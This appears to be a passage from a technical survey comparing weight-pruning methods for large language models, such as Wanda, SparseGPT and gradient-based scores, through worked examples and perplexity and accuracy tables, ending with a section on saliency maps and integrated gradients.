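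Suppose an output has weights 2 and 0.5, and the calibration text has two tokens, with inputs (1, 10) and (1, 8). The original outputs are 7 and 6. XXᵀ has 2 and 164 on its diagonal and 18 off it, so Wanda's scores are 2·√2 ≈ 2.8 and 0.5·√164 ≈ 6.4. The methods give these results when they delete one weight:

| Method | Deleted weight | Other weight afterwards | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | 0.5 | 2 | 41 |
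| Wanda | 2 | 0.5 | 8 |
| SparseGPT | 2 | 0.72 | 0.10 |

Wanda and SparseGPT delete the same weight, so the difference in their errors comes from the update. Magnitude pruning followed by the best update would raise the surviving weight to 6.5 and leave an error of 0.5, less than Wanda's. The update reduces the error only because the two inputs are correlated. If the second token were (1, −10), the off-diagonal entry would be zero and no update could reduce the error.

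Wanda also compares each weight only with others that feed the same output, and removes the same share of each output's weights. Sun and colleagues found that this worked better than comparing weights across a whole layer, both for Wanda and for magnitude pruning. They didn't see this benefit in image classifiers.

### Why magnitude pruning fails

Magnitude pruning treats every input as equally large. Sun and colleagues cite earlier findings that once language models reach about 6 billion weights, a few features become roughly 100 times larger than typical ones. Setting these features to zero badly damages predictions. Since the error from deleting a weight depends on the square of its input, deleting a weight on one of these features causes about 10,000 times as much error as deleting an equal weight on an ordinary feature.

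On OPT-175B, magnitude pruning preserved accuracy only up to 10 per cent sparsity, and accuracy collapsed beyond 30 per cent. SparseGPT reached 60 per cent sparsity with little loss of accuracy. Sun and colleagues compared both methods with Wanda on the LLaMA models, using the same calibration text for Wanda and SparseGPT. The table shows the models' mean accuracy in per cent on seven tasks, with no examples in the prompt.

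| Method | Sparsity | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 65B | LLaMA-2 7B | LLaMA-2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 0% | 59.99 | 66.97 | 59.71 | 67.08 |
| Magnitude | 50% | 46.94 | 62.74 | 51.14 | 60.93 |
| Wanda | 50% | 54.21 | 66.67 | 56.24 | 67.03 |
| SparseGPT | 50% | 54.94 | 66.30 | 56.24 | 67.28 |
| Magnitude | 2:4 | 44.73 | 61.28 | 45.58 | 59.95 |
| Wanda | 2:4 | 48.53 | 62.84 | 48.75 | 64.14 |
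| SparseGPT | 2:4 | 50.60 | 62.57 | 50.94 | 63.89 |

In the 2:4 rows, magnitude pruning and Wanda both remove two weights from each of the same groups of four and leave the others unchanged, so Wanda's lead of 1.6 to 4.2 points comes from its score alone. SparseGPT gains about 2 more points on the 7B models, which reflects both a different mask and its weight update. On the two largest models, SparseGPT and Wanda differ by less than half a point.

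### The order of the columns

In the two-weight example, reversing the columns changes SparseGPT's result. The weight of 0.5 now comes first, and its score is 0.5 because the other weight can compensate for it. The weight of 2 has no weight to its right to compensate for it, so its score is 8. SparseGPT deletes the weight of 0.5 and ends with an error of 0.5 instead of 0.10.

Su and Wang (2026) tried to find a better order for SparseGPT to process a layer's columns. Their method, *ROSE*, uses Wanda's score to predict which weights SparseGPT will delete, then adds up the scores of those weights for each column and each block of 128 columns. It processes the columns and blocks with the largest totals first, while many weights remain to compensate. It reorders a layer only if the block totals vary enough. Su and Wang move whole blocks so that the mask stays nearly the same, which suggests that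 most of any improvement comes from better compensation. This doesn't fully separate the effect of compensation from that of the mask, because the order also affects the scores.

In one attention layer of LLaMA2-7B at 70 per cent sparsity, the relative output error was 0.220 with magnitude pruning, 0.140 with Wanda, 0.088 with SparseGPT and 0.072 with ROSE. ROSE's advantage over SparseGPT was smaller for the whole model, which Su and Wang assessed by perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token (lower is better). At the same sparsity, LLaMA2-7B had a perplexity of 27.68 with SparseGPT and 26.38 with ROSE, and the 70B model had 9.34 and 9.29. The unpruned 7B model has a perplexity of 5.47, so both methods had damaged it severely. At 2:4 sparsity, the 7B model's perplexity was 11.00 with SparseGPT and 10.73 with ROSE. On LLaMA3-8B at 60 per cent sparsity, SparseGPT did slightly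 better, with 15.23 against ROSE's 15.50.

ROSE took 5.15 minutes to prune LLaMA2-7B, slightly longer than SparseGPT at 4.76 minutes, while Wanda took 1.75. Sun and colleagues report that Wanda's score can be 300 times faster to compute than SparseGPT's, but over a complete run on a model of this size, Wanda saves about three minutes compared with SparseGPT.

### Adding gradients of the loss

In *The LLM Surgeon*, van der Ouderaa, Nagel and colleagues restore the gradient covariance that the layer-wise Hessian leaves out. They use K-FAC to approximate each layer's empirical Fisher matrix as G ⊗ A, where G comes from the gradients at the layer's outputs and A from its inputs. The score for the weight from input j to output i is

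w²/(2·[G⁻¹]_ii·[A⁻¹]_jj)

Weights now score higher if they feed outputs that strongly affect the loss. This makes scores comparable across layers, so the method ranks all the weights in one list. When it deletes a weight, it can also adjust weights that feed other outputs, because G describes how errors at different outputs combine. The table compares perplexity on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

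| Model | Unpruned | SparseGPT, 50% | LLM Surgeon, 50% | SparseGPT, 2:4 | LLM Surgeon, 2:4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 27.65 | 33.17 | 30.30 | 45.51 | 44.64 |
| OPT-1.3B | 14.62 | 26.77 | 15.47 | 29.44 | 25.10 |
| OPT-2.7B | 12.47 | 12.88 | 12.68 | 14.92 | 14.64 |
| OPT-6.7B | 10.86 | 11.92 | 10.97 | 13.01 | 12.10 |
| Llama-2 7B | 5.12 | 6.51 | 6.08 | not tested | not tested |

LLM Surgeon does better throughout this table, though SparseGPT was marginally ahead on OPT-2.7B at sparsities of 30 per cent or less. The gains don't all come from the gradients. LLM Surgeon also prunes in five rounds, recomputes the curvature between them, and calculates updates that account for many deleted weights jointly, while SparseGPT makes one pass. In the usual 2:4 format, all four weights in a group feed the same output and have the same [G⁻¹]_ii, so G cannot change their ranking. The improvement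 at 2:4 must therefore come from the updates or the repeated rounds.

The tests on removing whole rows and columns give better evidence that gradients help. Two of the baselines prune in many rounds and leave the remaining weights unchanged, but one uses only activations and the other also uses gradients. With 20 per cent of Llama-2 7B removed, perplexity was 15,630 with activations alone and 9.14 with both. The full LLM Surgeon, which also updates the remaining weights, reached 6.18. Gradients evidently help a great deal in comparing parts of different layers, because the same output error can do far more damage in one layer than in another. SparseGPT and Wanda largely avoid this problem by removing a fixed share of the weights from every layer.

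In *MOONSHOT*, Afriat, Meng and colleagues (2026) ran the same pruning algorithms with two Hessians: the layer-wise XXᵀ and the empirical Fisher of the model's loss. The table shows perplexity on C4, a collection of web text.

| Model and sparsity | Algorithm | Layer-wise Hessian | Loss-based Hessian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, 50% | SparseGPT | 27.15 | 29.14 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, 50% | Wanda | 35.71 | 30.48 |
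| Llama-3.2-1B, 60% | Wanda | 117.71 | 88.87 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, 50% | SparseGPT | 17.61 | 18.12 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, 50% | Wanda | 18.88 | 18.20 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, 60% | Wanda | 41.98 | 40.28 |

Wanda doesn't update the surviving weights, so its improvement with the loss-based Hessian came from a better mask. SparseGPT, which also needs the off-diagonal entries for its updates, did better with the layer-wise Hessian. A likely reason is that the Fisher estimate used only 128 gradients for layers with thousands of inputs, while XXᵀ is computed from every token in the calibration text.

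The Wanda result also shows a limitation of K-FAC. Multiplying every score in an output's row by the same number would not change their order. If Afriat and colleagues still compared weights within each output, their gain must depend on which inputs are large on the text where that output affects the loss. K-FAC loses this information because it averages activations and gradients separately.

The paper's own method, MOONSHOT, minimizes a weighted sum of the two objectives. At 60 per cent sparsity on Llama-3.2-1B, it reduced SparseGPT's C4 perplexity from 63.6 to 50.3 and Wanda's from 117.7 to 86.6. The loss-based Hessian alone reduced Wanda's perplexity to 88.9, so it accounted for most of that improvement. For SparseGPT, the paper used the combined objective only in the attention layers, to save computation. Accuracy on seven tasks changed much less than perplexity. For SparseGPT, it rose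 from 41.9 to 42.1 per cent at 60 per cent sparsity and fell by less than 0.1 points at 2:4. The paper also tuned the weighting separately for each case, using perplexity on training text, while the original methods had no such tuning.

### Preserving differences between outputs

Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *The Sparsity Whisperer*, note that some neurons give very different outputs for similar inputs and are unusually sensitive to pruning. They therefore try to preserve the differences between a layer's outputs on different tokens. They randomly pair each token with another from the same sequence, subtract one token's inputs from the other's, and collect the differences in a matrix ΔX. The difference Hessian is ΔXΔXᵀ.

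In the two-weight example, the difference between the tokens is (0, 2). The first input is always 1, so deleting its weight lowers both outputs by 2 and leaves the difference between them unchanged. The difference Hessian therefore gives this deletion a score of zero, although the layer's outputs have changed considerably. To limit such errors, Kong and colleagues mix in the ordinary Hessian with a weight of 1 per cent.

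They use the difference Hessian in three methods:

- Wisp replaces Wanda's ‖x_j‖ with the size of the differences in input j.
- Wisp+ calculates a separate score for each neuron, using the 0.5 per cent of token pairs whose outputs differ most relative to the distance between their inputs.
- Whisper uses the mixed Hessian in SparseGPT, for both the mask and the updates.

All three change the scoring only in the gate and up projections, two of the three weight matrices in each feed-forward block. The rest of the model uses ordinary Wanda or SparseGPT. The table shows WikiText-2 perplexity.

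| Model and sparsity | Unpruned | Magnitude | Wanda | Wisp+ | SparseGPT | Whisper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, 50% | 5.12 | 14.89 | 6.31 | 6.25 | 6.09 | 6.04 |
| Llama 2 7B, 2:4 | 5.12 | 54.39 | 10.53 | 9.20 | 8.18 | 7.56 |
| Llama 2 7B, 65% | 5.12 | 37,000 | 18.81 | 13.17 | 10.64 | 9.46 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, 50% | 1.34 | 40.27 | 2.75 | 2.72 | 2.59 | 2.57 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, 2:4 | 1.34 | 10.55 | 4.60 | 4.50 | 4.20 | 4.06 |
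| Llama 3.1 405B, 65% | 1.34 | 11,000 | 5.64 | 5.48 | 4.86 | 4.68 |

Using activations matters far more than any later refinement. At 50 per cent sparsity, the four methods that use them are close together, and the gaps widen as more weights are removed. Wisp+ and Wanda both leave the surviving weights unchanged, so they differ only in the mask. At 65 per cent on Llama 2 7B, Wisp+'s better mask closes more than two-thirds of the gap between Wanda and SparseGPT. On Llama 3.1 8B it closes only about 29 per cent (Wanda 36.48, Wisp+ 30.09, SparseGPT 14.51), so a better importance score doesn't always make up for not updating the surviving weights.

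The benefit of Wisp and Whisper may come from ignoring the constant part of each input. Kong and colleagues show that the random differences give, on average, the same matrix as subtracting each input's mean, apart from a constant factor, and that subtracting the mean performs almost identically. This explanation is simpler than their own, which is based on the need to separate similar inputs. The further gains from Wisp+ support their explanation better, because Wisp+ selects pairs that a neuron separates strongly.

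Solving the ordinary layer-wise problem more thoroughly can help more than changing the Hessian. ALPS, a slower optimizer with the same objective as SparseGPT, reduced the perplexity of Llama 2 7B at 2:4 sparsity to 7.22, compared with 7.56 for Whisper. Using the mixed Hessian in ALPS reduced the perplexity further, to 7.04.

The 405B results also complicate the claim that larger models are easier to prune. Frantar and Alistarh found that larger OPT models lost less accuracy at a given sparsity. In Kong and colleagues' tests, removing half the weights with SparseGPT multiplied perplexity by 1.3 for Llama 3.1 8B and by 1.9 for both the 70B and 405B models. Yet the average benchmark score fell less for the 70B model (4.9 points) than for the 8B model (8.4 points). They did not run the benchmarks on the 405B model. One possibility is that the larger models had memorized parts of WikiText-2,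 which would explain their very low initial perplexity, and lost some of that memory when pruned.

### Dependence on the calibration text

Wanda and SparseGPT both measure XXᵀ on a sample of text, often 128 sequences from C4. Frantar and Alistarh found that results were stable when the number of samples was a small multiple of the layer's width. Su and Wang found that longer sequences reduced perplexity for both SparseGPT and ROSE.

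The choice of calibration text may matter more than these refinements to the methods. At 2:4 sparsity, SparseGPT gave Llama 2 7B a WikiText-2 perplexity of 11.00 when Su and Wang calibrated it on C4, and 8.18 when Kong and colleagues calibrated it on WikiText-2's own training text. The sequence lengths also differed, but the unpruned perplexities were only 0.35 apart, so most of the gap probably comes from the calibration text. The gap of 2.82 is several times the 0.62 by which Whisper improved on SparseGPT.

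Calibrating on text similar to the test data can make a pruned model look better than the original. Van der Ouderaa and colleagues calibrated and tested on WikiText-2, and removing a tenth of OPT-2.7B's weights with SparseGPT lowered its perplexity from 12.47 to 12.00. Their gradient-based score gave 12.09 without updating the remaining weights, so using similar text to choose which weights to remove was enough to produce most of the improvement. Magnitude pruning, which uses no calibration text, raised perplexity to 12.60.

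Updating the remaining weights may therefore help most on text that resembles the calibration sample. On Llama 2 70B at 2:4 sparsity, Kong and colleagues measured a WikiText-2 perplexity of 4.71 for SparseGPT and 4.97 for Wanda, but nearly equal benchmark averages of 57.05 and 57.13. In MOONSHOT's tests, which used C4 for calibration, pruning Llama-3.2-1B to 60 per cent sparsity with SparseGPT multiplied its perplexity by 4.5 on C4 and 5.6 on WikiText-2. Perplexity on a single collection of text can thus exaggerate how well a method preserves the model's general performance.

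### Features inside pruned models

Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, studied how pruning changes a model's internal representations. They trained sparse autoencoders on original and pruned versions of three models with 1 to 2 billion weights. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to express a model's activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary, and researchers often find that individual features correspond to recognizable concepts. Borobia and colleagues counted a feature from the original model as surviving if it and a feature from the pruned model were each other's closest match, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

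Wanda preserved more features than magnitude pruning. At 30 per cent sparsity, 67 per cent of features in Gemma 3 1B survived with Wanda and 52 per cent with magnitude pruning. In Gemma 2 2B, the figures were 79 and 21 per cent. Rare features survived more often than common ones. When magnitude pruning removed 30 per cent of the weights in Gemma 3, 76 per cent of the rarest fifth of features survived, compared with 15 per cent of the most common fifth. Borobia and colleagues suggest that common features are more vulnerable because they depend on weights shared by many computations.

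The way the autoencoders were trained may explain part of this pattern. When Borobia and colleagues trained two autoencoders on the same model from different random starting points, fewer than 4 per cent of the features matched. The much higher survival rates seem to come from comparing autoencoders that shared a starting point. A feature that rarely fires gets few training updates, so it may match only because it stayed close to its initial value in both autoencoders. Comparing autoencoders trained on the original and pruned models from different starting points would test this.

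Autoencoders that others had already trained on the original models avoid the problem. On Gemma 3, one of these left 1.1 per cent of the variance in the original model's activations unexplained. With half the weights removed, it left 2.4 per cent unexplained for Wanda and 7.7 per cent for magnitude pruning. This is better evidence that Wanda changes the activations less than magnitude pruning does.

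Similar activations don't guarantee a working model, however. At 50 per cent sparsity, the Wanda-pruned Gemma 3 had a perplexity of 34,020, against 64.2 for the original. At 20 per cent, Wanda preserved more features than magnitude pruning but had a perplexity of 286, against 93.8 for magnitude pruning. This contradicts the paper's statement that Wanda consistently performed better.

Borobia and colleagues also removed single features and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when nothing changes. In the original Gemma 3, the average divergence was 0.695 for the features that best survived pruning and 0.696 for those that survived worst. In the other models, the two averages differed by at most 1.2 per cent, so how well a feature survived pruning did not predict its effect on the output.

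## Pruning followed by further training

SparseGPT and Wanda prune models that will not be trained further. If the remaining weights can adapt, they may compensate for a poor choice of which weights to delete. In the previous section's two-weight example, adjusting the surviving weight almost eliminated the difference between the errors left by magnitude pruning and Wanda. In 2026, experiments on large language models appeared to conflict on whether the choice of score still matters after such an adjustment.

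### Reconstructing one block at a time

Wagner, Roux and colleagues (2026), in *A Free Lunch in LLM Compression*, pruned models with up to 72 billion weights and then adapted them one transformer block at a time. A transformer block has an attention part and a feed-forward part, and a large model has dozens of blocks in sequence. To get each block's input, they ran calibration text through the pruned blocks before it. They used the original model's output at the same point as the target. They kept the mask fixed and used gradient descent on the block's surviving weights to reduce the squared difference between its output and the target. Each block could therefore correct some of the error from earlier blocks. Because the method needs gradients for only one block at a time, a model with 32 billion weights fits on a single graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory.

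SparseGPT also adjusts surviving weights, but only one weight matrix at a time. Adapting a whole block usually works better, because its matrices can compensate for one another. After Wanda pruned LLaMA-2-13B to 2:4 sparsity, adapting each matrix separately gave a perplexity of 7.59, while adapting whole blocks gave 6.22. Adapting several blocks together brought no further improvement.

Block-wise reconstruction also compares well with training on the whole model's loss. On LLaMA-3-8B with half its weights removed, it reached a perplexity of 7.68 in 1.4 hours. MaskLoRA, which trains a small set of added weights on the model's loss, reached 7.70 in 19 hours and used 64 times as much text.

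The next table shows WikiText-2 perplexity at 2:4 sparsity, before and after reconstruction with 256 calibration sequences.

| Model | Magnitude, before | Magnitude, after | Wanda, before | Wanda, after | SparseGPT, before | SparseGPT, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 21,017.80 | 31.35 | 65.86 | 20.48 | 28.16 | 19.54 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 27,844.06 | 23.07 | 22.10 | 12.59 | 16.17 | 12.92 |
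| Qwen-2.5-7B | 5,974.84 | 10.18 | 15.98 | 9.60 | 13.02 | 9.69 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 36.09 | 10.06 | 9.90 | 6.98 | 9.14 | 7.01 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 7.37 | 7.04 | 7.71 | 6.22 | 7.62 | 6.39 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 38.34 | 6.31 | 37.52 | 6.50 | 7.11 | 6.71 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 6.23 | 4.60 | 5.02 | 4.56 | 5.22 | 4.79 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 226.30 | 5.93 | 5.99 | 5.86 | 6.83 | 6.39 |

On the 72B model, reconstruction turned a useless magnitude-pruned network into one that slightly beat SparseGPT, but on the 0.5B model magnitude pruning was still far behind. After reconstruction, magnitude pruning trailed the best method in average accuracy on seven tasks by 3.8 points on the 0.5B model and by only 0.9 on the 72B model.

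Size is only part of the explanation. On Qwen-2.5-7B, the three methods finished within about 0.1 points of one another in accuracy. On LLaMA-2-13B, which is nearly twice as large, magnitude pruning finished 4.4 points behind SparseGPT. Something else about the Qwen models, perhaps their training, seems to make the choice of mask less important.

A good importance score can also make reconstruction unnecessary. Without reconstruction, Wanda gave the 72B model a perplexity of 5.99 and an accuracy of 69.31 per cent. Magnitude pruning needed reconstruction to reach similar values, 5.93 and 69.03 per cent. Some of the other perplexities measured before reconstruction are unreliable. For Qwen-2.5-32B, Wanda's perplexity was 37.52 with 256 calibration sequences and 8.00 with 1,024, although accuracy was the same.

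Wagner and colleagues conclude that mask selection "becomes negligible", but their main comparison supports this only for large models at 2:4 sparsity. That pattern limits how bad a mask can be, because each group of four weights has only six possible masks and pruning cannot remove a whole row or layer, whichever score is used.

### A score from the optimizer's running average

Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, removed up to 99 per cent of the weights and found large differences between methods even after long retraining. Their method, BEST, takes its score from Adam, a widely used training algorithm that adapts the step size for each weight. To do this, Adam keeps a running average v of each weight's squared gradient and updates it at every step:

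v_new = 0.999·v + 0.001·g²

The derivation starts from the Optimal Brain Damage score, ½·H_ii·w_i². It replaces the Hessian with the Fisher matrix, and the Fisher matrix with the empirical Fisher. The diagonal of the empirical Fisher is the average squared gradient, which v already estimates. The score is therefore

½·v·w²

and needs no extra gradient calculations. On OPT-125M, calculating the average squared gradient afresh before each deletion gave no consistent improvement.

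The objections to the empirical Fisher apply here too. Suppose the one-weight network from the first section has w = 1 and two training examples, both with x = 1, whose correct outputs are 0 and 2. The gradients on the two examples are 1 and −1, which average zero, so the network is at a minimum. The average squared gradient is 1, so the score is ½, which matches the increase in average loss when the weight is deleted. If the correct outputs were −1 and 3, the network's larger errors would change the gradients to 2 and −2 and raise the score to 2. Deleting the weight would still raise the average loss by ½, because the curvature in this example doesn't depend on the errors.

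The score v·w² also contains no second derivatives. It is an average of (g·w)², the square of the first-order score g·w. Jang and colleagues call v·w² a second-order score because of its derivation.

BEST trains the model for 4,000 steps on 524 million tokens. During the first 2,000 steps, it ranks all the weights in a single list every 40 steps and deletes those with the lowest scores. It does most of this pruning early, so with a target of 99 per cent sparsity, about 87 per cent of the weights are gone after 1,000 steps. The set of deleted weights then stays fixed for the last 2,000 steps while the remaining weights continue to train.

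For comparison, Jang and colleagues pruned models in one step with magnitude, Wanda or SparseGPT and retrained them on the same number of tokens. These are the WikiText-2 perplexities for LLaMA-2-7B, which has a perplexity of 5.47 before pruning:

| Sparsity | Magnitude, retrained | Wanda, retrained | SparseGPT, retrained | BEST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 7.72 | 8.06 | 7.74 | 7.52 |
| 90% | 13.18 | 15.61 | 13.41 | 11.60 |
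| 95% | 20.52 | 21.87 | 18.75 | 13.48 |
| 99% | 50.40 | 44.52 | 35.53 | 19.67 |

After the same retraining, magnitude pruning does slightly better than SparseGPT at 70 and 90 per cent sparsity but much worse at 99 per cent. The choice of pruning method therefore matters at 99 per cent, even between one-shot methods.

### Separating the score from the schedule

BEST differs from the retrained baselines in its score, its gradual schedule and its global ranking. To measure the effect of the schedule, Jang and colleagues used BEST's score to prune the model in one step and then retrained it. At 70 per cent sparsity, the perplexity was only 0.01 higher than with gradual pruning. At 90 per cent it was 14.11, worse than retrained magnitude pruning. At 99 per cent it was 28.35, so the schedule accounts for 8.68 points of the 30.73-point gap between BEST and magnitude pruning. The score and the global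 ranking together account for the other 22 points.

A second experiment separates the effect of the score from that of the ranking, but only on OPT-125M, a much smaller model, and only up to 90 per cent sparsity. All versions in this table use the gradual schedule, and the figures are again WikiText-2 perplexities.

| Score | 70%, ranked within layers | 70%, ranked globally | 90%, ranked within layers | 90%, ranked globally |
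|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | 32.44 | 34.54 | 47.62 | 54.79 |
| First-order | 36.61 | 36.49 | 56.32 | 54.30 |
| ½·v·w² | 31.28 | 30.77 | 44.49 | 43.84 |

At 90 per cent sparsity, the new score beats magnitude by 10.95 when weights are ranked globally, but by only 3.13, or about 7 per cent, when they are ranked within layers. Most of the larger gap arises because global ranking harms magnitude pruning, while the new score gains only 0.65 from it. Typical weights differ in size between kinds of matrix, so a global ranking by magnitude removes nearly all the weights from two of the matrices in the attention layers.

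These results support the score, but they can't show how much it contributes to the result at 99 per cent sparsity on LLaMA-2-7B. Measuring that would require a run on the larger model with the same gradual schedule but with magnitude in place of ½·v·w², ideally with both kinds of ranking.

### Gradients during gradual pruning

Like the Optimal Brain Damage score, ½·v·w² relies on the average gradient being close to zero, which soon stops being true during gradual pruning. Zhu, Bezek and Goksel (2024) raised this problem in *FGGP* for image classifiers pruned during training. A weight with a large gradient is still changing, so its current size is a poor guide to its eventual importance. At each pruning step, they kept the half of the weights with the largest gradients and deleted the smallest weights from the other half.

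In tests on a VGG-19 network, selecting by gradient first worked better at high sparsity than selecting by magnitude first. Some comparisons with other methods were too close to show a clear winner. The broken assumption also harms ½·v·w² less than its derivation suggests, because the average of a squared gradient is the variance of the gradient plus the square of its mean. A weight that training is still pushing in one direction therefore gets a higher score.

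### Averaging absolute gradients

*Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely* (Randrianantenaina, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tests the score more directly. Its method, ETAPS, freezes the original weights and trains corrections to a small number of them, about 1.2 per cent in LLaMA-2-7B. At high sparsity, it deletes weights in 32 rounds. The training after each round grows from 8 steps to 248, because the model becomes harder to repair as it gets sparser.

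ETAPS scores a weight by taking the absolute value of its gradient on each small batch of text, averaging these values over the training period since the last deletion, and multiplying the average by the weight's magnitude. An ablation changed only this score, replacing it with either magnitude alone or a version that averaged the signed gradients before taking the absolute value. The table gives WikiText-2 perplexity.

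| Model | Sparsity | Mean absolute gradient | Magnitude only | Signed gradients averaged first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 50% | 14.84 | 17.62 | 20.37 |
| | 70% | 20.26 | 24.50 | 35.58 |
| | 90% | 54.64 | 118.31 | 103.91 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 50% | 10.14 | 11.20 | 17.20 |
| | 70% | 17.12 | 22.87 | 32.25 |
| | 90% | 36.01 | 58.04 | 58.27 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 50% | 6.66 | 6.71 | 9.31 |
| | 70% | 10.99 | 12.06 | 17.55 |
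| | 90% | 20.98 | 32.64 | 33.22 |

Averaging the gradients before taking absolute values was worse than ignoring gradients in eight of the nine cases. As with the first-order score for channels, opposite signs cancel. The gradients of 1 and −1 in the example above average to zero, even though deleting the weight would raise the loss. Training brings most weights close to such a balance, and the remaining signed averages depend partly on which texts happened to be in the sample. Taking absolute values first measures how large the weight's gradients are on individual batches.

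Squaring has the same effect, because it also removes the sign before averaging. If the gradients of all weights had distributions of the same shape, the square root of v would be proportional to the average absolute gradient. BEST and ETAPS would then rank the weights in the same order, apart from differences caused by averaging over different periods and batches. The two scores measure almost the same thing, although the papers describe one as second-order and the other as gradient-weighted.

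This also explains the poor first-order results on OPT-125M. For the first-order score, Jang and colleagues used Adam's other running average, which keeps the sign of the gradients. They attribute the advantage of ½·v·w² to curvature, but the two scores also differ in whether the sign is removed before or after averaging. A first-order score that took absolute values before averaging might have done just as well.

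The ETAPS ablation has two weaknesses. Randrianantenaina and colleagues ran each configuration only once, though the gaps at 90 per cent sparsity are so large that they are unlikely to come from chance alone. They also ranked the weights globally in every version, which put magnitude at a disadvantage on OPT-125M. On LLaMA-2-7B at 90 per cent sparsity, their own score gave almost the same perplexity whether they removed the same share of weights from every matrix (20.88) or ranked globally (20.98). They did not test magnitude with equal shares, so part of its deficit may come from how many weights it left in each matrix.

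Other parts of the method mattered at least as much as the score. On LLaMA-2-7B at 90 per cent sparsity, removing all the pruned weights in one step raised perplexity from 20.98 to 34.17, about as much as scoring weights by magnitude did. Removing them over four rounds brought it down to 22.04. Without training the corrections, perplexity was 463.

### Sparsity, size and the amount of training

Differences in sparsity explain some of the conflict between the studies. With half the weights of LLaMA-2-7B removed, using magnitude in ETAPS raised perplexity by only 1 per cent. At 70 per cent sparsity, retrained magnitude pruning was within 3 per cent of BEST, and its average accuracy on seven tasks was slightly higher, at 52.18 per cent against 52.06. At 90 per cent sparsity, using magnitude in ETAPS raised perplexity by 56 per cent. Retrained image classifiers showed a similar pattern, with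 curvature scores clearly ahead of magnitude only at extreme sparsity. When only one weight in a hundred remains, far fewer weights can compensate for a deleted one than when half remain.

Model size probably matters as well, at least at moderate sparsity. In the ETAPS ablation at 50 per cent sparsity, using magnitude raised WikiText-2 perplexity by 19 per cent on OPT-1.3B, 10 per cent on LLaMA-3.2-3B and 1 per cent on LLaMA-2-7B. On C4, the increases were 6, 11 and 4 per cent, which is a less regular trend, but the largest model again had the smallest increase. This agrees with the reconstruction results of Wagner and colleagues.

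There is no comparable evidence that larger models withstand extreme sparsity better. At 95 per cent sparsity, Jang and colleagues measured perplexities of 20.52 for retrained magnitude pruning and 18.75 for retrained SparseGPT on LLaMA-2-7B. On the 13B model, the perplexities were 45.48 and 16.25. The two models used different learning rates, which may have contributed to the difference, but the larger model's size did not make up for the poor mask from magnitude pruning.

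The effect of the kind of training is harder to separate from the other differences between the studies. Wagner and colleagues let all the surviving weights adapt, but only to match the original model's activations. BEST also trains all the surviving weights, but on the loss of the whole model. ETAPS trains few weights and uses about 67 million tokens, roughly an eighth of BEST's usual amount. Less training should leave more errors uncorrected and make the choice of which weights to prune more important, but none of the three studies varied the amount of training while comparing scores.

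More training helps greatly by itself. At 99 per cent sparsity on LLaMA-2-7B, BEST reached a perplexity of 41.05 with 67 million tokens from C4 and 19.67 with 524 million tokens from a broader and cleaner collection. BEST with the smaller budget did worse than SparseGPT retrained with the larger one.

The score thus matters most in models that pruning has badly damaged. At 99 per cent sparsity on LLaMA-2-7B, BEST achieves much lower perplexity than retrained magnitude pruning, but their average accuracies are 37.84 and 36.48 per cent, against 59.67 for the unpruned model. Even at 70 per cent sparsity, accuracy can fall sharply while perplexity rises little. BEST raised the perplexity of Qwen3-8B only from 6.93 to 9.00, but the model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics problems, fell from 87.64 to 28.05 per cent. In one problem about a worker's pay, the pruned model calculated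 the hourly overtime rate correctly but did not multiply it by the number of overtime hours.

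## Input saliency maps with and without the Hessian

The same derivatives that score weights can explain a single prediction. We hold the weights fixed and differentiate with respect to the input (the pixels of an image, or the numbers that represent each word of a text). The result is a saliency map, with one score for each pixel or word. As in pruning, the simplest methods use only the gradient, and researchers disagree about how much the Hessian adds.

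### From gradients to integrated gradients

Let f(x) be the network's score for the class we want to explain. The plain gradient map gives input i the score ∂f/∂x_i, which measures how the output responds to a slight change in that input. This is not the same as the input's contribution. In a linear model, input i contributes its coefficient multiplied by its value, so a natural extension to networks is gradient times input:

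x_i·∂f/∂x_i

The gradient times the input is the first-order pruning score with an input in place of a weight, and it fails in the same way where the function is flat. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so its product with the input is also zero, even though setting x to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0. The second derivative there is zero too, so adding the Hessian would not help.

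Their solution, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline x′ to the actual input. The baseline represents the absence of information, such as a black image. The score is

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i)·∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average is ½, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives 1, the full change in the output. The scores for all the inputs always add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. Approximating the integral takes 20 to 300 gradient calculations. *SInGE* (Yvinec, Dapogny and colleagues, 2022) adapts the idea to pruning by adding up gradients while a neuron's weights shrink towards zero.

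The scores depend on the baseline. With a black baseline, a black pixel always scores zero, even if its darkness is what identifies the object. The way the method divides credit is also partly a convention. If f outputs the smaller of two inputs, and the inputs are 1 and 3, integrated gradients with a zero baseline gives all the credit to the input equal to 1. Switching the inputs on one at a time and averaging over the two possible orders gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring either answer is somewhat subjective. They also argued that certain axioms single out integrated gradients. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, note that later work found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and they supply four sets of axioms that do single it out among a class of methods.

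### The input Hessian of a ReLU classifier

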